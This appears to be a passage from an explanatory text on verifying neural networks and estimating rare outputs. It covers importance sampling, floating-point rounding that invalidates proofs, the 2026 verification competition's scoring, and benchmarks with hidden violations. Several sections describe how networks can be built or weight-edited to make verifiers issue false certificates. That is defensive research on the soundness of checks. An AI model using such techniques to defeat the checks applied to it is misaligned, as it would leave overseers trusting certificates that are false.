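If a model gives a billion answers a day, an event with a probability of one in a billion per answer is likely to happen within a day. Supporting a probability that low by ordinary sampling takes about three billion samples without a violation, as explained earlier. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate the probability that a small transformer outputs a particular token on random inputs, when that token is too rare to find by sampling.

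Importance sampling makes the inputs that trigger the output token more common, then corrects for this. Suppose the output requires two particular tokens in two particular positions, each with a probability of 1/50,000. The true probability is 4 × 10^−10. If we instead choose each of the two tokens half the time, a quarter of the samples trigger the output. We made each token 25,000 times more common, so we weight each of these samples by (1/25,000)², or 1.6 × 10^−9. A quarter of that is 4 × 10^−10, the true probability. The difficulty is finding which tokens to favor, and Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients or a random walk to do this.

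The alternative is to extrapolate from ordinary inputs. If the margin follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability that it falls to zero or below is about 3 × 10^−7. This method doesn't require finding a triggering input, but the answer depends entirely on the assumed curve.

The table gives average error scores (lower is better) for two of the transformers over eight kinds of input, such as English text and computer code.

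| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Bell curve for the margin | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Extrapolation from internal activations | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling with gradients | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling with a random walk | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Importance sampling did best on average, but neither version of it was reliably better than the other. On one kind of input, the second model's scores were 6.8 with gradients and 2.0 with a random walk.

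*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, so its estimate drops to zero. This is the most dangerous kind of error because it makes the model look safe. Extrapolation from activations tends to overestimate, because extreme activations are more common than the assumed curve allows. The paper proposes a new way to evaluate estimates and an estimation method that, like the multilevel splitting of Webb and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities of reaching successive score levels.

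As with splitting, these estimates don't limit what an attacker who chooses the prompt can achieve. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) also estimate robustness to altered inputs statistically rather than proving it. Their method doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it can be used on commercial models.

### How far these methods are from deployed models

| Method | Largest model in the work above | What a success establishes |
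|---|---|---|
| Complete verification of an embedding box | classifier with 128 hidden neurons | the class is the same throughout the box |
| Bound propagation, whole model | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | tiny noise probably doesn't change the next token |
| Bound propagation, one attention layer | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | tiny noise probably doesn't change the most-attended token |
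| Verification of one layer's stand-in | from Llama 3.2 1B, about a billion parameters | the stand-in stays within δ of the layer on a given set |
| Compact proof | one attention layer | a minimum accuracy over all inputs |
| Rare-output estimation | small transformers | an estimated probability, with no guarantee |

The gap in input length is even bigger than the gap in model size. The second-layer tests on GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium used inputs of only eight tokens. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that Z.ai released in June 2026, accepts a million tokens, according to Webrazzi's *Z.ai'dan 1 milyon token bağlam penceresine sahip açık ağırlıklı kodlama modeli* (2026). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would allow about 10^4,700,000 sequences of that length.

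Certification time also grows much faster than model size. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2, but certifying its second layer took about 120 times as long per input, even with half the ε. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of terms their method has to track. They kept only 1.6% of the columns in the linear approximation, and keeping more would tighten the bounds but take even longer.

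## Checking a reported boundary

Two carefully built tools can disagree about whether a property holds when the margin is close to zero. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation. This rounding changes the margin slightly, so it can change the answer only near the boundary.

### A correct proof that fails on a computer

In the worked example, both neurons are on for every input in the box within 0.01 of (0.739, 0.5) in the maximum norm, so g is 1.5 − 2·x1 there. The lowest value of g in the box is 0.002, at x1 = 0.749, so the property holds everywhere in the box.

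Now suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. The input (0.749, 0.497) lies in the box, and the result depends on the order of the additions:

| Quantity | Exact | Three digits, x1 + x2 first | Three digits, x2 − 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.246 | 1.25 | not computed |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.246 | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| g | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

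The proof is correct, but the property fails on one of the two computers. For inputs with three decimals, rounding changes g by at most 0.005 here, so only inputs with margins within 0.005 of zero are at risk. Standard 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, which makes the strip of at-risk inputs much thinner.

A verifier rounds its own calculations too. It can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its range is certain to contain the exact output, but the range may still not contain the output that the deployed network computes. In the example, a range from 0.001 to 0.003 contains the exact margin of 0.002 but not the computed margin of −0.002. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference by building networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's operations and change their behavior accordingly,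 and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

### How much rounding matters in trained networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding can invalidate verifiers' guarantees. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the size of this problem for a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and is formally proven correct. The certifier approves an input if its margin exceeds L·ε, where ε is the radius and L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. L usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, and this slack might have been enough to offset the rounding errors.

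On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

Someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and canceled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.49 and then subtracting it gives 0.5. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. With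 similar changes, at least 204 certificates were false for pictures of clothing and at least 370 for color photographs.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's solution adds a second term to the test, so the margin must exceed L·ε plus an upper bound on the rounding error anywhere within the radius. The method computes this bound layer by layer and checks that no intermediate number becomes too large for the computer's number format.

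In the worked example, L is 2 for Euclidean distance, so the exact test certifies any radius below 0.25 at (0.25, 0.5), where g is 0.5. With three-digit arithmetic, the margins at the starting point and at the other input can each be wrong by 0.005, so the test requires 0.5 > 2ε + 0.01 and certifies any radius below 0.245.

On real networks, the new test takes milliseconds per input, and it rejected every certificate that Murray showed was false. It rejected few other certificates on most of the networks but more on the color photographs, where comparing the network with a high-precision run before deployment recovered most of them. Another verifier, ERAN, also allows for rounding, but in 32-bit arithmetic it lost most of its certificates on most of the image networks because its bound on the rounding error was too loose.

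Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the tests used separate Python code that has no formal proof. PyRAT's developers promise bounds that allow for rounding when the verifier runs on a CPU, but not when it runs on a GPU. A reader therefore needs to know which program produced a result and what hardware it ran on.

### How the 2026 competition checked counterexamples

Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted a counterexample even if it missed the required conditions by a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. Suppose the lowest value of the margin g in the domain is 0.00005 and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool correctly proves that g is always positive. Another submits the input where g is 0.00005, which is within the tolerance of a violation. A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem, because a tool can then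 submit a real violation that lies just outside the domain.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rules for 2026. The organizers ran the network on each submitted input with fixed software versions, and ignored the output the tool had reported. For the property g > 0, the rules work like this:

| Submitted input | Recomputed margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| in the domain | zero or negative | accepted, and overturns another tool's proof |
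| in the domain | above zero, at most 0.0001 | full points, but cannot overturn a proof |
| in the domain | above 0.0001 | rejected |
| outside the domain, even slightly | any | rejected |

Two opposite answers can still both earn points under the second row, but the organizers no longer treat the near-violation as evidence against the proof. The fixed software also rounds, so a different computer might give a different answer very close to the boundary.

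### Wrong and unsupported answers

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools lost points this way. The published count of wrong answers combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so a tool with a high count does not necessarily produce unreliable proofs.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported | Where | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safenlp, the rest in 16 other benchmarks | a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples |
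| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safenlp, 8 in SoundnessBench | not given |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safenlp, 4 elsewhere | not given |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu | not given |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in altered digit images, 3 in ACAS Xu | not given |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | probably its unsound "holds" answers |
| CORA | 1 | sat_relu | not given |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | probably an invalid counterexample |

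The last cause is inferred. No other tool answered that problem, so nothing could have contradicted a proof. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no recorded wrong answers.

A tool's clean record is weaker evidence that its proofs are correct than that its counterexamples are. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. For example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on vision transformers, which process images. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no tool found a violation. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its score would have been the same if the other 77 proofs were false. On one set of photographs, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT's vision-transformer result deserves a closer check.

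In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

### Testing verifiers with hidden violations

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount the Marabou case as a reason for building problems with known answers. A verifier usually looks for violations with PGD before it attempts a proof, so an obvious violation would not test the proof at all. They therefore hid violations as follows:

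1. Choose random inputs and labels, and pick a random violation near the edge of the box around half of the inputs.
2. Train a network to give the wrong label at each chosen violation, but only by a small margin, because a larger one makes the violation easier to find.
3. At the same time, train it to give the correct label on the inputs that PGD finds, including those from the last 300 rounds of training.
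4. Attack the finished network with 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each and with a collection of other attacks. Keep only the violations that these attacks miss.

This produced 206 hidden violations in 26 networks. In one network with 25 inputs, where each input could change by 0.5, the hidden violations were on average about 0.00026 from the decision boundary. A cube that extends this far in every direction fills about 10^−82 of the box of allowed inputs, which is far too little to find by sampling.

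α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image by their averages. With neuron splitting, each tool "proved" all ten properties with hidden violations on two of these networks. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It assumed that neighboring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 such properties on three other networks. Its developers suspected the way it used an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

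Two verifiers that use the same library can share a bug, so their agreement on a result is not independent evidence.

The 2026 competition used a newer version of the benchmark, with 60 problems on two networks. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found violations in 45 problems, Vibecheck in 39, and PyRAT in 7. CORA and SuperSimple found none. Five tools proved the property for the same 14 problems, and one problem remains open. The violations are therefore still hard for many tools to find, but no longer for the best ones.

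### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. For a ReLU network, the proof lists the cases from branch and bound and gives a set of multipliers for each. The checker multiplies each case's inequalities by its multipliers and adds them. If the sum is a contradiction, that case contains no violation.

The earlier proof for the box within 0.3 of (0.25, 0.5) had three cases. Each row below assumes a violation, g ≤ 0, and writes f2 for the second neuron's output:

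| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 0.5 − f2 ≤ 0 and f2 ≤ 0.35 | 0.5 ≤ 0.35 |
| First on, second off | 0.5 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 0.55 and −x2 ≤ −0.2 | 0.5 ≤ 0.35 |
| Both on | 1.5 − 2·x1 ≤ 0 and 2 times x1 ≤ 0.55 | 1.5 ≤ 1.1 |

All three results are impossible. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every on/off combination and that bounds such as f2 ≤ 0.35 are correct.

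Finding suitable multipliers can require solving a linear program, while checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier is not a concern. But the proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

The main overhead is storage and checking time, which both grow with the number of cases. For example, if a search ends in a million cases and each has 1,000 multipliers, it produces a billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at 64 bits per number. Zhou and colleagues also point out that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, so it can't test other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

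A company can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove something about a network without revealing its weights. The arithmetic in these proofs loses even more precision, and earlier systems did not properly account for this. The system in *Azkaban* (Baluta and colleagues, 2026) does, using interval bounds that are loose but take little compute. It produces fairness proofs up to about 100 times as fast as the previous best system and can also prove robustness.

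### "No violation in one million samples"

If the samples are independent, this claim means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in a million inputs violate the property. A system that handles ten million similar inputs a day could still violate it up to 30 times a day. The claim also does not cover attackers, who choose their inputs.

The result applies only to the distribution the samples came from. A million images of random noise, for example, give almost no information about photographs. The team should also fix the number of samples in advance, because discarding batches with violations and reporting a clean one does not support the claim.

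Sampling has an advantage over most proofs when the samples run on the deployed software and hardware, because the results then include the effects of rounding.

### "Proved for radius 0.01"

If a sound verifier reports that a property holds within 0.01 of an input, the property holds at every input within that distance. The result doesn't cover other starting inputs or larger radii. The critical radius may be 0.011 or 0.5, since 0.01 may be the only radius anyone tried.

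How much change a radius allows depends heavily on the norm, and also on the pixel scale. For an image of 784 pixels, a radius of 0.01 in the maximum norm allows every pixel to change by 0.01, a Euclidean distance of up to 0.28. If all the pixels change equally, a Euclidean radius of 0.01 allows only about 0.00036 each. If pixels range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, a change of 0.01 allows two steps, but if they range from 0 to 255 in whole steps, it allows none.

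The claim "proved for radius 0.01" for the box around (0.739, 0.5) is true in exact arithmetic but false on one of the three-digit computers. Publishing the lowest proved margin, here 0.002, would let readers compare it with the possible rounding error of 0.005.

### "These four features decide the output"

The claim could mean that the four features are a sufficient subset for one input. Even if someone has proved this, "decide" is too strong, because another four features may also be sufficient, and changing the original four may not change the output.

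If the prediction is the same throughout the domain, any four features are sufficient to determine it, and so is the empty set. So a claim that four features are sufficient is informative only if the subset is minimal, and only for the stated range of the free features.

We also need to know whether the evidence is a proof or a sample, because feature subsets found by sampling, such as those from Anchors, often fail a verifier's check. The claim would be easy to check for an ACAS Xu network, because fixing four of the five inputs leaves a single line, which we can trace exactly.

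The table lists the details that someone needs in order to judge each claim:

| Detail | One million samples | Radius 0.01 | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | distribution of the inputs | starting input and valid range | range of every free feature |
| Norm | needed if samples came from within a radius | always needed, with the input scale | needed if free features stay within a radius |
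| Arithmetic | precision, software and hardware | exact or rounded, and the lowest proved margin | exact or rounded, if proved |
| Fixed features | any that the sampling did not vary | any that the proof did not vary | the four features and their values |
| Weights | version tested | version proved, and any later rounding | version checked, and any later rounding |
| Timeouts | runs that gave no answer | inputs left undecided | features kept because the verifier gave no answer |
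| Coverage | number of samples and confidence level | number of inputs tried and proved | number of inputs for which the subset was checked |
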